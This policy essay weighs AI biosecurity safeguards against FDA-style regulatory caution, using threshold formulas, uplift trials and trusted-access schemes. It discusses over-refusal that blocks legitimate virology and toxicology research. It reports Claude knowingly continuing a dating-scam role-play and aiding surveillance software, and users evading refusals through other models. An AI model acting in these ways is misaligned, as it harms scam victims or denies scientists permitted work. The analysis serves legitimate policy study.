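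The biologist who wrote Cremieux's guest post rejected the comparison with drugs, arguing that India and Turkey control medicines more loosely without many deaths, that American flying stayed safe after Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, and that the United States once restricted cryptography as a munition. The cryptography case is the closest, because it also involved export controls on software. The others are weaker, because the 1978 law freed fares and routes but left aircraft safety rules in place, and in 2022 the World Health Organization linked contaminated Indian-made cough syrups to the deaths of 66 children in The Gambia.

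### What does a developer gain by saying yes?

FDA officials earn the same salary whether they approve a drug or not. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It earns less when its models turn customers away, which should push it towards allowing requests, at least those that many customers make.

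Anthropic also has a lot to lose. In October 2026 it applied to sell shares to the public, which required it to list the risks to investors. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that these filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, they included lawsuits over harm caused by its models. As with drugs, patients whose cure came late almost certainly couldn't sue. The law is unsettled even for people injured by a model's answer. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed.

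Suppose that serving professional virologists and toxicologists brings in 0.3% of a developer's revenue, and that a scandal would wipe out 10% of the company's value. If the company's value is proportional to its revenue, refusing these scientists pays when it lowers the chance of a scandal by more than 3 percentage points (0.3 ÷ 10). The table repeats this for other cases:

| Share of revenue from the requests | Reduction in risk needed if a scandal costs 10% | Reduction in risk needed if a scandal costs 50% |
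|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.3 points | 0.06 points |
| 0.3% | 3 points | 0.6 points |
| 3% | 30 points | 6 points |
| 30% | Refusal never pays | 60 points |

These numbers are made up, except for 0.03%, which was Anthropic's estimate of the share of traffic its hidden limits would affect. With them, a company trying only to protect its value would refuse rare requests over tiny risks and accept large risks on common ones.

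The number of patients the research might help doesn't appear in the calculation. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create. A company that sells research tools to a vaccine maker probably keeps even less of the vaccine's value. In the earlier threshold model, this gives AI developers a low *v* for a different reason from the FDA's. FDA officials overlook the benefit because nobody sees it, while an AI developer might see it and still receive almost none of it.

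The developer's losses are also limited. Investors expect Anthropic to be worth over $1 trillion, according to CBS News, and its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. A catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage would cost them no more than one that did $1 trillion. For the worst outcomes, then, a developer may undercount the harm as well as the benefit.

A disaster at one AI company would also hurt its rivals. Mint reported Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's model could damage the whole industry's reputation. Each company therefore has a reason to want rules that bind the others. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company had written far less about the risks to everyone else. A company must use its prospectus to disclose what could hurt its shareholders, and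 a delayed cure would hurt them only through lost sales.

Competition also limits how cautious a developer can be. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic won't slow its development unless the whole industry does. He also noted that the filing discussed customers' problems with Fable's data retention. Anthropic had already said that keeping data for 30 days, which helps it detect misuse, carried "real costs" with customers. Its revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, which Zvi considered slow by its standards, but he also blamed stronger competitors and unpopular Opus models, so the effect of the safeguards can't be isolated.

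Shareholders won't be able to force Anthropic to loosen its safeguards. According to Zvi, a single special share gives the company's founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they can accept lower profits for the sake of safety. They could also ignore shareholders who want more caution.

Competition also limits what one AI company's restriction can achieve. When the FDA rejects a drug, no American company can sell it. When Anthropic blocked the chikungunya work, the platform the researchers used began sending blocked questions to a competitor's more permissive model. Access to competitors' models also limits the harm to honest scientists, as long as the companies don't all block the same things. But companies that fear the same regulators and headlines may block the same things, which would leave open models as the main alternative.

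### Which conditions hold?

| Condition behind the FDA critics' argument | For AI developers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patients can't tell that caution harmed them | Holds | Nobody can identify the users of a treatment that doesn't exist yet |
| The professionals whom caution obstructs stay quiet | Mostly fails | Scientists who see a refusal complain publicly; filtered data leaves them little to complain about |
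| Victims of a wrongful permission are easy to identify | Partly holds | Police can recover chat logs, but may not recognise a biological attack |
| Decision-makers take the blame for permitting too much | Holds | The June order came without a known victim |
| They gain nothing by permitting more | Fails | They sell the answers, though rare requests earn them little |
| One gatekeeper controls access | Mostly fails | Rivals and open models remain, but federal vetting could align the rules |
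| Wrongful permissions correct themselves | Partly holds | A developer can retrain a classifier within weeks, but can't take back an answer |

The conditions predict that a developer will be too cautious about requests that earn little and could cause a scandal, and too lax about requests that earn a lot and do harm that is spread out or hard to trace.

Professional virology fits the first half. Few customers need help with it, a disaster would bring terrible publicity, and Fable still blocked most biology research in November. Questions from students and patients are more common and less dangerous, and Anthropic unblocked most of them in August. The hidden limits on AI research also affected very little traffic, but Anthropic could just as well have set them to protect its lead.

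The evidence for laxity is weaker. Anthropic's misuse report describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, the profiles sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people. In a few conversations, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A developer might be lax here because paid companions are a legitimate business and losses like the victims' rarely make the news. But the studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, so the safeguards may simply have failed to recognise the scam. Claude also helped Iranian security units with surveillance software after refusing their explicit requests to profile people. That too could reflect how hard it is to judge code without knowing its purpose.

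A developer that cared only about safety would act similarly in many of these cases, because the requests that would cause the worst scandals are often the most dangerous ones. To tell the two motives apart, researchers would need cases where the danger of a request doesn't match the blame the developer would face. One example is a request involving a virus whose deliberate release would look natural, since the AI developer would probably escape blame. Anthropic's classifier did block the chikungunya requests, which counts a little against the theory that developers protect only themselves.

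## Is heavy caution a mistake when the feared harm is a pandemic?

Heavy caution is a bias only if it is out of proportion to the stakes. In the earlier model of drug approval, when a drug's possible benefit and harm are equal, an official who counts only a tenth of the benefit patients lose when a good drug is rejected will demand a 91% chance that the drug is good. An official who counts the full benefit will also demand 91% if the possible harm is ten times the benefit, so nobody could tell the two apart from their decisions alone. Similarly, a high refusal rate on virology questions doesn't show that an AI developer is biased. That depends on how much harm the answers could do and how likely they are to do it.

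### A harm that stops when sales stop

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, without testing its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, recounts how the company shipped 633 crates and the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover them. More than 100 people died, but the danger ended once the inspectors had collected the bottles.

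Vioxx did far more harm, because millions of people took it over five years. Even so, the number of victims grew in step with the number of patients, and the harm largely ended after Merck withdrew the drug.

An infection can spread without further help from the person who released it. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. Shutting down an AI model that had helped the attacker would not slow the spread. Real outbreaks slow as people become immune or avoid each other, and many die out early, but the 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 million people.

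Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) cites the potential for spread as one reason to worry more about biological weapons than other kinds. It adds that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made the materials easier to get. Anthropic nonetheless classed the risk as low probability and high impact, and said its staff disagreed about how large it was.

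The argument that contagion justifies heavy caution applies to only some of what the safeguards block. Anthrax doesn't normally pass between people, and the 2001 anthrax letters killed five. Toxins don't spread between people at all. Fable 5 sent questions about toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, as it did with questions about virology. But a toxin attack is more like a poisoned batch of medicine than a pandemic. It could still kill many people, so some caution makes sense, but a developer needs a separate reason to be as strict about venom as about influenza.

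### Where the FDA's methods fit badly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked in *An FDA for AI?* whether approval regulation would work for the most advanced AI models. Carpenter is the political scientist who traced the FDA's caution to its reputation. He and Ezell listed the conditions that let the agency do its job and found that AI doesn't yet meet several of them. They took no position on whether the FDA's rules are good for patients.

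Their concern was a government regulator. A developer that restricts its own model escapes some of the difficulties:

| Difficulty for a regulator | Does a developer restricting its own model face it? |
|---|---|
| Users can retrain a model or build tools around it, so it is unclear what counts as a new product | Partly. The developer controls a model on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published |
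| The company that offers a model to the public may not be the one that built it | Rarely, because the developer usually runs its own safeguards |
| Nobody can put a probability on harms that have never happened | Yes, in full |
| Companies may skip tests or withhold the results | No, but outsiders then have to trust the developer |
| Unregistered or foreign developers may ignore the rules | Yes, because a blocked user can go to them |

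The third difficulty matters most here. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver and how to measure the damage, and a large trial produces enough cases to count. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but can't say how likely they are. They think that with AI, people may not even be able to list all the possible events.

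Safety testers try to fill the gap by "red-teaming", which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices because their designers had not imagined one. Red-teamers, too, can test only for disasters they have thought of.

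Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the most restrictive rule available, and that anyone planning for a worst case should also consider how people would respond to it. But they accept that the most catastrophic risks may call for strict rules from the start. The FDA acquired its powers gradually over most of a century, often after a disaster. Congress could learn from the 100 deaths of 1937, but learning the same way from an engineered pandemic would mean far more deaths.

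### When does blocking pay?

A simple calculation can show how much these stakes matter. Suppose a classifier flags some requests, and a share *m* of them come from people planning an attack. Blocking a harmless request loses value *b* on average. Answering a malicious one has a chance *q* of causing an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened, with damage *L*.

Blocking the average flagged request then costs (1 − *m*)*b* and prevents an expected loss of *mqL*. It pays if

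*q* > (1 − *m*)*b* / (*mL*).

This is the rule for approving a drug, with the terms relabeled. The probability that the drug is good becomes the probability that the user is harmless (1 − *m*), the benefit becomes *b*, and the harm becomes *qL*. Montazerhodjat and Lo set their limits for drug trials in a similar way, by weighing the harm from each kind of mistake.

Suppose *L* is $1 trillion. At $10 million per life, which is close to the figure that US agencies use, that is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. The table shows how likely an answer to a malicious request would have to be to cause an attack before blocking was worthwhile:

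| Value lost per harmless request blocked (*b*) | If one flagged request in a million is malicious | If one in 100 million is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 100 | Practically certain |

Only the product of *m* and *q* matters. If a real attacker needed a thousand answers, each answer would be less likely to be decisive, but malicious requests would be more common by the same factor.

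Suppose a developer's classifier blocks 10 million requests a year, almost all of them harmless. If each block costs $1, blocking costs $10 million a year, which is worthwhile if it prevents more than one trillion-dollar attack every 100,000 years. At $100 per block, it has to prevent more than one every 1,000 years, and at $10,000 per block, more than one every ten years.

A developer can therefore justify blocking a question when the user loses very little, even if it thinks an attack is extremely unlikely. To justify blocking work worth thousands of dollars a request, it must think the risk is much higher. The thresholds also depend on *L*. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Using that figure for *L* would divide every threshold in the table by 16.

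### Nobody knows the inputs

Anthropic has described five cases of worrying biological research done with its models, but did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It also hasn't published how many biology requests its classifiers flag, so outsiders know neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction *m*.

Some people with bad intentions do seem to consult AI. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, describes an alleged plot that Indian police investigated in 2025. A doctor and others had reportedly used chatbots and AI search tools to find out how to make ricin, a poison. It isn't clear that the answers helped them, and ricin doesn't spread from person to person. The case shows that *m* is probably above zero for biology as a whole, but not how large it is.

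The chance *q* is no easier to estimate, because there is no attack to study. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, but argues that the inquiry should continue. That is reasonable, but researchers have to infer *q* from experiments in which volunteers do part of what an attacker would do.

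The value *b* varies enormously. A student who gets a slightly worse explanation of mitochondria loses at most a few cents' worth of help. A virologist who has to do a week's analysis by hand loses thousands of dollars' worth of time, and the patients who might have benefited could lose much more.

The developer also partly determines *m* by deciding how much to flag. Suppose a classifier flags a million requests, one of them malicious. Of these, 900,000 are elementary questions in Anthropic's "safety margin". The other 100,000 are dual-use, and there is a 99% chance that the malicious request is among them.

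With *b* at $1 and *L* at $1 trillion, blocking the dual-use requests is worthwhile if *q* is above about one in 10 million, while blocking the elementary ones is worthwhile only if *q* is above about one in 11,000. This difference, which an average over all million requests would hide, supports Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to narrow the margin. But professionals lose more than students when the system blocks them, and the two thresholds would be the same if each dual-use block caused a loss of about $900.

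There is a further problem with relying on the size of *L*. Natural pandemics also happen, and some of the scientists whom the safeguards block are trying to stop them. Suppose that answering a harmless request has a chance *r* of preventing a pandemic as bad as the one that the developer fears. Then *b* is equal to *rL*, and blocking pays only if

*mq* > (1 − *m*)*r*.

The damage *L* cancels out. For homework questions, *r* is essentially zero and the enormous stakes still favour blocking. For vaccine research, the stakes are enormous on both sides, so the developer has to ask whether an answer is more likely to help cause a pandemic or prevent one. The Covid-19 vaccines saved millions of lives in their first year, so *r* can't be left out.

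### What people can get elsewhere

The calculation so far assumes that a blocked user gives up, but both scientists and attackers can try another model. A fallback has a similar effect because it gives both groups the weaker model's answer.

Suppose that blocked scientists can recover a share *t* of what they lost by going elsewhere, and that a share *s* of the danger also reappears elsewhere. The threshold becomes

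*q* > (1 − *m*)(1 − *t*)*b* / (*m*(1 − *s*)*L*).

If *s* and *t* are both 90%, the threshold doesn't change, because blocking does a tenth of the good and a tenth of the harm that it seemed to do. Open-weight models therefore make the dispute less important, but don't by themselves show that either side is right. If attackers switch more easily than scientists, so that *s* is 99% and *t* is still 90%, the threshold is ten times higher.

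Safeguards on closed AI models could hinder scientists more than attackers, or less. An attacker would probably prefer a model running on a private computer, where no company can read the conversation, while a hospital or university may restrict which AI systems its staff can use. But scientists can apply for trusted access to the best closed models, and an attacker would have to fool the people who check applications. Scientists can also ask colleagues.

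Access to rival models also affects how developers judge their own. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared its Beam model with the open-weight model Kimi K3 before releasing it. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, using only the model they had been assigned. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, but nobody tried the plans out.

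The trial had few participants, and one result was an outlier. Reflection said it could conclude only that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors." This is a stronger conclusion than the trial can support. A small, noisy comparison of two models might miss a real difference between them, and it can't show whether either one helps more than a search engine does.

Comparing each new model with those already available makes sense for a single decision, because withholding help that people already have achieves little. This approach can go wrong over many decisions. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release looks important, but the total increase after ten releases could be large.

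The gap between open and closed models also limits how long blocking can work. SecureBio estimated the gap at about four months. The biologist who wrote Cremieux's guest post thought restrictions would delay access to the best capabilities by less than a year, because Chinese developers would catch up. If so, many blocked attackers will only have to wait.

A few months' delay is still useful to the extent that governments and others use it to prepare. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sella Nevo of RAND, a US research organisation, told the newspaper that nobody knows how fast the technology will advance or who will misuse it first, but that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now."

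### Does AI actually help people make weapons?

Researchers have tried to estimate uplift by giving some volunteers an AI model and others only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the main studies. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) These are five of the biological ones:

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
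|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan an attack | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 people | Basic laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Not given | Plan how to acquire a weapon | Scores 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 |
| Oxford, Berkeley, SecureBio and others, 2026 | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Novices 4.2 times as accurate |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | No significant uplift on the main outcome |

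The fourth study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), reported that novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice directing them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Those safeguards were evidently weak, so the study provides little evidence about classifiers as broad as Fable 5's.

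The best evidence from a real laboratory is the last study in the table, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave about half access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The others could use the internet but not AI.

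Both groups spent 39 four-hour sessions on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had equipment, materials and a list of goals, but nobody taught them how to do the work. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

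So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on some other measures. In cell culture (keeping cells alive in a dish), 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. People with AI also got further through almost every stage of the work.

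When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They warned against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, because newer models and more skilful users could do better. Unlike a real attacker, the volunteers didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project.

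One common explanation for why the models helped so little is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation. But the models also often gave incorrect advice, according to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who reviewed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They found that 2026 models were more accurate.

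The trial's result may still hold if the main obstacle was practical skill, but it is already out of date if the main obstacle was bad advice. Better written answers don't prove that a novice would succeed in the laboratory, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is a poor defence because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a new experiment. The trial supports their argument on cell culture, where more than half of the novices succeeded even without AI, but not on the full sequence, which about 94% of all participants failed to complete.

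Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more from AI, because they ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Filippa Lentzos, a security specialist at King's College London quoted by Digi24, thinks the more immediate danger comes from organisations that already have laboratories, since AI amplifies their expertise.

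### The evidence on Fable 5

Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift". Its June system card, which gives the basis for that judgement, is more hesitant. The card covers two thresholds. The first is whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. Anthropic found this "difficult to say with full confidence" but decided to act as if it could. The second is whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that it could not, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

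One exercise gave the strongest sign of expert-level ability. Six biologists with doctorates, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the six were experts on plant disease. Two of the three non-expert teams beat all the expert teams. Graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to write without AI.

Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. With only six teams, the same pattern would turn up one time in five if all the teams were equally good, so it is consistent with Anthropic's explanation. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise doesn't show how big the specialists' advantage would have been without it. No one tested the plans on a plant, either.

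In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic found that the model was poor at coming up with original ideas, made over-optimistic plans and sometimes carried out instructions it had already identified as flawed. Anthropic rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from new weapons as low, "but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty".

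This is weak evidence of a large effect and reasonably good evidence that the danger is growing. It also complicates the case for the classifier, because Anthropic thought that the model would most help well-resourced teams of experts and that a determined state could have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted version, for example by stealing it. In the formula, that means a large *s* for the attackers who would benefit most. The classifier would do more against a capable individual or a small group, for whom Anthropic's evidence is less clear.

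Some outside experts think the present risk is smaller. According to enikos.gr's report on a *New York Times* analysis, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, said models like Claude have a relatively limited effect on today's biosecurity risk. He was more worried about future models trained directly on biological data such as DNA.

### Who should have to prove what?

When the evidence is this thin, the decision often depends on who has to prove their case. American drug law puts the burden on the company that wants to sell a drug. The biologist in Cremieux's post would put it on whoever wants to restrict a technology, arguing that every technology is dual-use, that companies mostly build products to satisfy customers, and that these products have rarely been dangerous enough to justify restricting them in advance. On this view, anyone who says AI is an exception should have to show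 it with data.

The biologist added that capabilities grow gradually, so society will have time to respond to real dangers, and did not accept Anthropic's unpublished tests as proof.

The critics have a good point about the tests. If a company's own unpublished results can justify any restriction, nobody can ever show that a restriction is wrong. Similarly, anyone free to choose a large enough *L* can use the formula to justify blocking almost anything. Asking for evidence about *m* and *q* can prevent that, as can following Carpenter and Ezell's advice not to base a rule on the worst thing anyone can imagine.

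The most convincing proof that AI can help someone start a pandemic would be a pandemic started that way. A safeguard that works also removes the evidence that it was needed, because nobody can identify the people who would have died in an attack that didn't happen. Critics of the FDA ask the public to count the unseen patients who died because a drug was late. By the same reasoning, the public should also count the people who are alive because somebody blocked an attack. Either group can be real even if nobody can name its members, but describing a group doesn't show that it is large.

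Gradual progress is reassuring only if people measure it in time. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5 four months later. Laboratory trials can show whether models help novices before anyone is attacked, but at this pace their results will usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

Too much caution is also easier to undo than too little. Anthropic loosened its biology classifier within two months of launch, and could have done so sooner if it had known more, but nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. This is a reason to restrict first and investigate afterwards, as in the earlier example, where waiting a year for a trial was better than approving a drug permanently. In that example, though, waiting was better because the trial took place. If a developer blocks virologists and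 nobody runs the experiments that might show the block to be unnecessary, the block holds up their work and they learn nothing from the delay. Reflection says that it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials on more capable models.

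## Which remedies for regulatory delay could work for AI safeguards?

Reformers have tried or proposed many remedies for slow drug approval, and at least five have rough counterparts in AI. None would be easy to evaluate now, because AI developers publish how much they have reduced blocking but not how many blocks stopped legitimate work.

### Expanded access and trusted access

Expanded access, also called compassionate use, lets a seriously ill patient take a drug that the FDA hasn't approved. The patient's doctor applies, an ethics board has to approve, and the manufacturer has to agree to supply the drug. The Government Accountability Office found in 2017 that the FDA had allowed 99% of the nearly 5,800 requests it received from 2012 to 2015.

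The manufacturer is often the obstacle to expanded access. In March 2014, Chimerix refused to supply an experimental antiviral to Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old with a life-threatening infection. After a social media campaign, the company and the FDA arranged a small trial within days, with Josh as the first patient. Few patients can mount a campaign like that, and expanded access doesn't help those whose doctors have never heard of the drug.

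Trusted access makes exceptions for people whom the general rule fits badly, as the FDA does for dying patients, but the vetting is harder because an AI developer has to consider whether the applicant is lying. The FDA can approve almost every request because a dying patient has no reason to fake the illness and can do little harm with the drug.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists Claude models with looser biology safeguards but keeps all the other safeguards in place. By early September 2026, Anthropic and the US government had enrolled the first participants, but only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic invited organisations doing biomedical research to apply to the "recently expanded" programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Most biologists therefore had no route to the strongest model for at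 least three months after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic does not appear to have published how long the biology review takes, how many people have enrolled or how many it has turned down.

OpenAI has several access schemes. In April 2026 it offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to selected business customers. Access was reserved for organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate research and have strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and their research must fit their institution's mission. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which concedes there that its standard safeguards "can create high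 friction for some researchers". The *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive work, such as tracking outbreaks and developing treatments. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published enrolment figures either.

These rules favour large institutions. A retired virologist has no employer to vouch for her, and a physics department that moves into protein design may struggle to show that the work fits its mission. Security requirements cost money, which was one reason public health laboratories gave up their select agent registration. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default. Hospitals and drug companies may not be able to accept that, and the interim exemption on Anthropic's product page covers only cybersecurity customers.

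Affiliation is also weak evidence of good intent. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that the person who wanted help altering chikungunya was affiliated with a military research institute. When Claude refused, that person used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to try less restricted models. Someone like that could pass a check of identity and employment, as could have Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

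Developers can limit the damage by giving vetted users only as much access as their work needs. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme has three tiers, and the company tested them on 10 multi-stage hacking challenges, with 50 attempts per tier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the results:

| Access | Result over 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | Every task blocked at the first prompt |
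| Defence | 46 blocked at some point, 4 succeeded |
| Red Team (adds authorised break-in testing) | None blocked, 34 succeeded |

The Red Team result matches the model's success rate without safeguards. The middle row shows that the Defence tier stops most offensive work. It doesn't show whether the tier lets defensive work through, which matters to legitimate users on that tier. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a similar test for biology.

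### Review deadlines and appeals

The user-fee law of 1992 made the FDA faster by committing it to deadlines. AI developers could set deadlines for deciding applications and for hearing appeals from people they have blocked or rejected.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* comes closest to a review deadline. Anthropic aims to respond to an application within seven business days with a decision or a request for more information, so it can meet the target without making a decision. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic expects to take a few days for the Defence tier and a few weeks for Red Team. Customers who use Mythos through an outside cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval.

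Anthropic says it might reject an applicant if, for example, it can't verify the organisation or the organisation mainly serves the military or the police. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access later, but it doesn't describe any way to appeal.

An appeals service wouldn't have to be large. If a developer blocks 10 million requests a year and users appeal 1% of them, reviewers who spend ten minutes on each appeal would need about 16,700 hours, the work of nine or ten full-time staff. The reviewers would have to know enough biology to judge the requests and answer quickly, because a virologist who can get an answer from another model in five minutes won't wait a week for a ruling.

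Deadlines can also lead to careless decisions, as they may have at the FDA, where approvals bunched just before the limit. A reviewer who is short of time risks less blame for a careless refusal than for a careless approval.

One remedy is to decide in advance what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. When a company asks to begin human trials, it may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An AI developer could likewise grant unanswered appeals about elementary biology, where wrongly granting one would do little harm. Doing this for work on influenza would be reckless, because attackers could flood the queue with appeals and wait for the deadline to pass.

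### Foreign approvals and shared vetting

Some critics want the FDA to accept drugs that trusted foreign regulators have already approved. Britain's regulator introduced a version of this in January 2024, with a faster route for drugs approved in places such as the United States, the European Union and Japan. Under a similar rule in the United States, Princeton would not have had to negotiate over the meningitis vaccine in 2013.

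Accepting foreign approvals also means accepting mistakes made by foreign regulators. Thalidomide was on sale in West Germany and Britain while Frances Kelsey, at the FDA, was refusing to approve it. The remedy would also help Americans less now than in the past, because most new drugs now reach them first.

AI developers could similarly accept one another's vetting, so that a laboratory approved by OpenAI could also use Mythos. Suppose three developers each wrongly reject 10% of honest scientists and wrongly accept 5% of impostors, their mistakes are independent, and everyone applies to all three if necessary.

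| Arrangement | Honest scientists rejected everywhere | Impostors accepted somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer vets separately | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Developers accept one another's approvals | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| One body decides for all three | 10% | 5% |

Sharing approvals saves honest scientists paperwork without making an impostor more likely to get in somewhere. However, it lets an impostor who gets in use all three models, and it applies the least careful developer's standard to everyone. A single body would stop more impostors than shared approvals would, but it would also shut out a hundred times as many honest scientists. The difference would be smaller in practice, because the developers ask for similar documents and so would make some of the same mistakes.

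The US government could become that single body. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic and the government jointly vet every member of the company's top cybersecurity tier, and that the government also helped develop the biology programme. If other developers adopt the same arrangement, a scientist whom officials distrust may have nowhere else to apply.

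### Thresholds by disease and by topic

Montazerhodjat and Lo argued that the FDA should demand less proof for drugs against deadlier diseases. An AI developer could likewise set its classifier's threshold for each topic according to how much damage an attack would do.

By the earlier formula, if each blocked request costs $100 and one flagged request in a million is malicious, blocking is worthwhile when answering a malicious request has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar pandemic. For a toxin attack that kills 1,000 people, a loss of $10 billion, the chance would have to be above 1 in 100. A developer that blocks toxicology as readily as virology, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, must therefore think that toxicology answers are much more likely to lead to an attack than virology answers are to lead to a pandemic, or that blocking costs toxicologists much less than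 virologists.

Loosening the standard of evidence for more severe diseases is a remedy that suits drugs better than AI. A more severe disease raises the value of a working drug while the harm from side effects stays about the same, so severity clearly favours a looser standard. A more dangerous virus raises both the value of a vaccine and the size of a possible attack, so wrongly refusing AI help and wrongly allowing it both become more harmful.

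The topic of a request is also easier to disguise than the disease a drug treats. An attacker can describe work on a dangerous virus as work on a harmless relative, whereas a company can't pass off a headache pill as a treatment for pancreatic cancer. Leong reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said people rarely ask a model outright to build a weapon. The danger comes from many small pieces of specialised help, each of which could fall under a permissive topic.

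### Withdrawal and monitored loosening

The AI counterpart of accelerated approval is to loosen a classifier, watch for misuse and tighten it again if necessary. A developer can complete this process much faster than the FDA, which took 12 years to withdraw the drug Makena.

Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August 2026 and again in November. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards on the newest models also monitor users across many requests, which should help with the piecemeal misuse that Klein described. However, some of that monitoring may move to customers, because Anthropic is introducing a system that stores conversations on their own servers and by default leaves any human review to them. This protects trade secrets, but it relies on an institution to catch an insider like Ivins.

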